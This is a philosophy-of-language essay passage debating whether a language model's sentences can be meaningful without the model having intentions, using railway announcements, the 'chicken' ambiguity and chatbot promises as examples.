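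A language model's sentences might be about the world even if none of its internal states are. Grindrod argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful without the model having mental intentionality. Words, unlike thoughts, belong to a public language, so they have meanings before any particular speaker uses them. If ants happened to trace the words "the bridge is closed" in the sand, we would learn nothing about a bridge from the marks, because the way people use English had no influence on the ants. But the way people use English strongly influences which sentences a language model produces.

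Automatic announcements at railway stations support this view. A computer puts them together from recorded words, and an announcement can be true or false about the 9.42 to Leeds even if nobody has ever had that thought about that train. One could object that the engineers who built the system intended its announcements to inform people about trains. But their intentions were general, and the rules of English determine what each announcement means.

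*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, a paper from 2025, takes the opposite view. Its argument has two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions or other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have the attitudes that this requires.

The paper supports its first premise by pointing out that the same words can often express different things. "The chicken is ready to eat" might mean that dinner is ready or that a hen is hungry, and we decide which by working out what the speaker intended. The paper extends this point to all words, since any expression has many possible interpretations. It supports the second premise with the vector grounding problem, arguing that a model trained only on text has no information about the things its words stand for.

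The chicken example only partly supports the first premise. If you found the sentence on a scrap of paper, you wouldn't know which of the two meanings the writer meant, but you would know it wasn't about trains, because the English words rule out nearly every other meaning. To reject this point, the paper has to show that speakers' intentions also connect the word "chicken" with chickens in the first place. Even if speakers' intentions established that connection long ago, it doesn't follow that each new use of the word needs another intention.

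A model might also have internal states that help settle what its words mean, as a speaker's intentions do. Its vector for a word depends on the surrounding text, so "chicken" could have one vector in a recipe and another in a story about a farm. Researchers could edit the vector and see whether the next sentence was about gravy or grain. If the sentence changed as expected, a fact about the model would favour one reading of the word over the other. Coelho Mollo and Millière would count this as support for their view that a model's sentences can get their meaning from its internal states. A defender of the first premise could still say that a speaker must want someone to understand the sentence in a certain way, and the experiment wouldn't show that the model wants anything.

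The two sides in this dispute are therefore looking for different evidence. Grindrod needs to show that a model's words are related in the right way to how people already use them, which is mostly a question about language and where the model got it. Supporters of the 2025 paper would want evidence that the model has attitudes of its own, such as an intention to communicate, and no degree of fluency would count as such evidence. A more direct test would be to check whether the model still gives a piece of information after being told that the listener already has it. But GPT-4's refusal to translate the explosives instructions showed that such a remark can change what a model does for unrelated reasons.

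If Grindrod is right, a sentence can be meaningful without expressing anyone's state of mind. When a chatbot writes "I'll remind you tomorrow", the words are a promise in English. To know whether they express an intention, we would have to find out whether some state of the system will last until tomorrow and produce the reminder, and whether that state would end if you no longer needed one. A model that keeps nothing after the conversation ends has no such state. If the model can add the reminder to a calendar program, the reminder may well arrive, but it is unclear whether the model, the calendar or the two together would have the intention. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about content, since many systems now combine a language model with an external memory and other tools.
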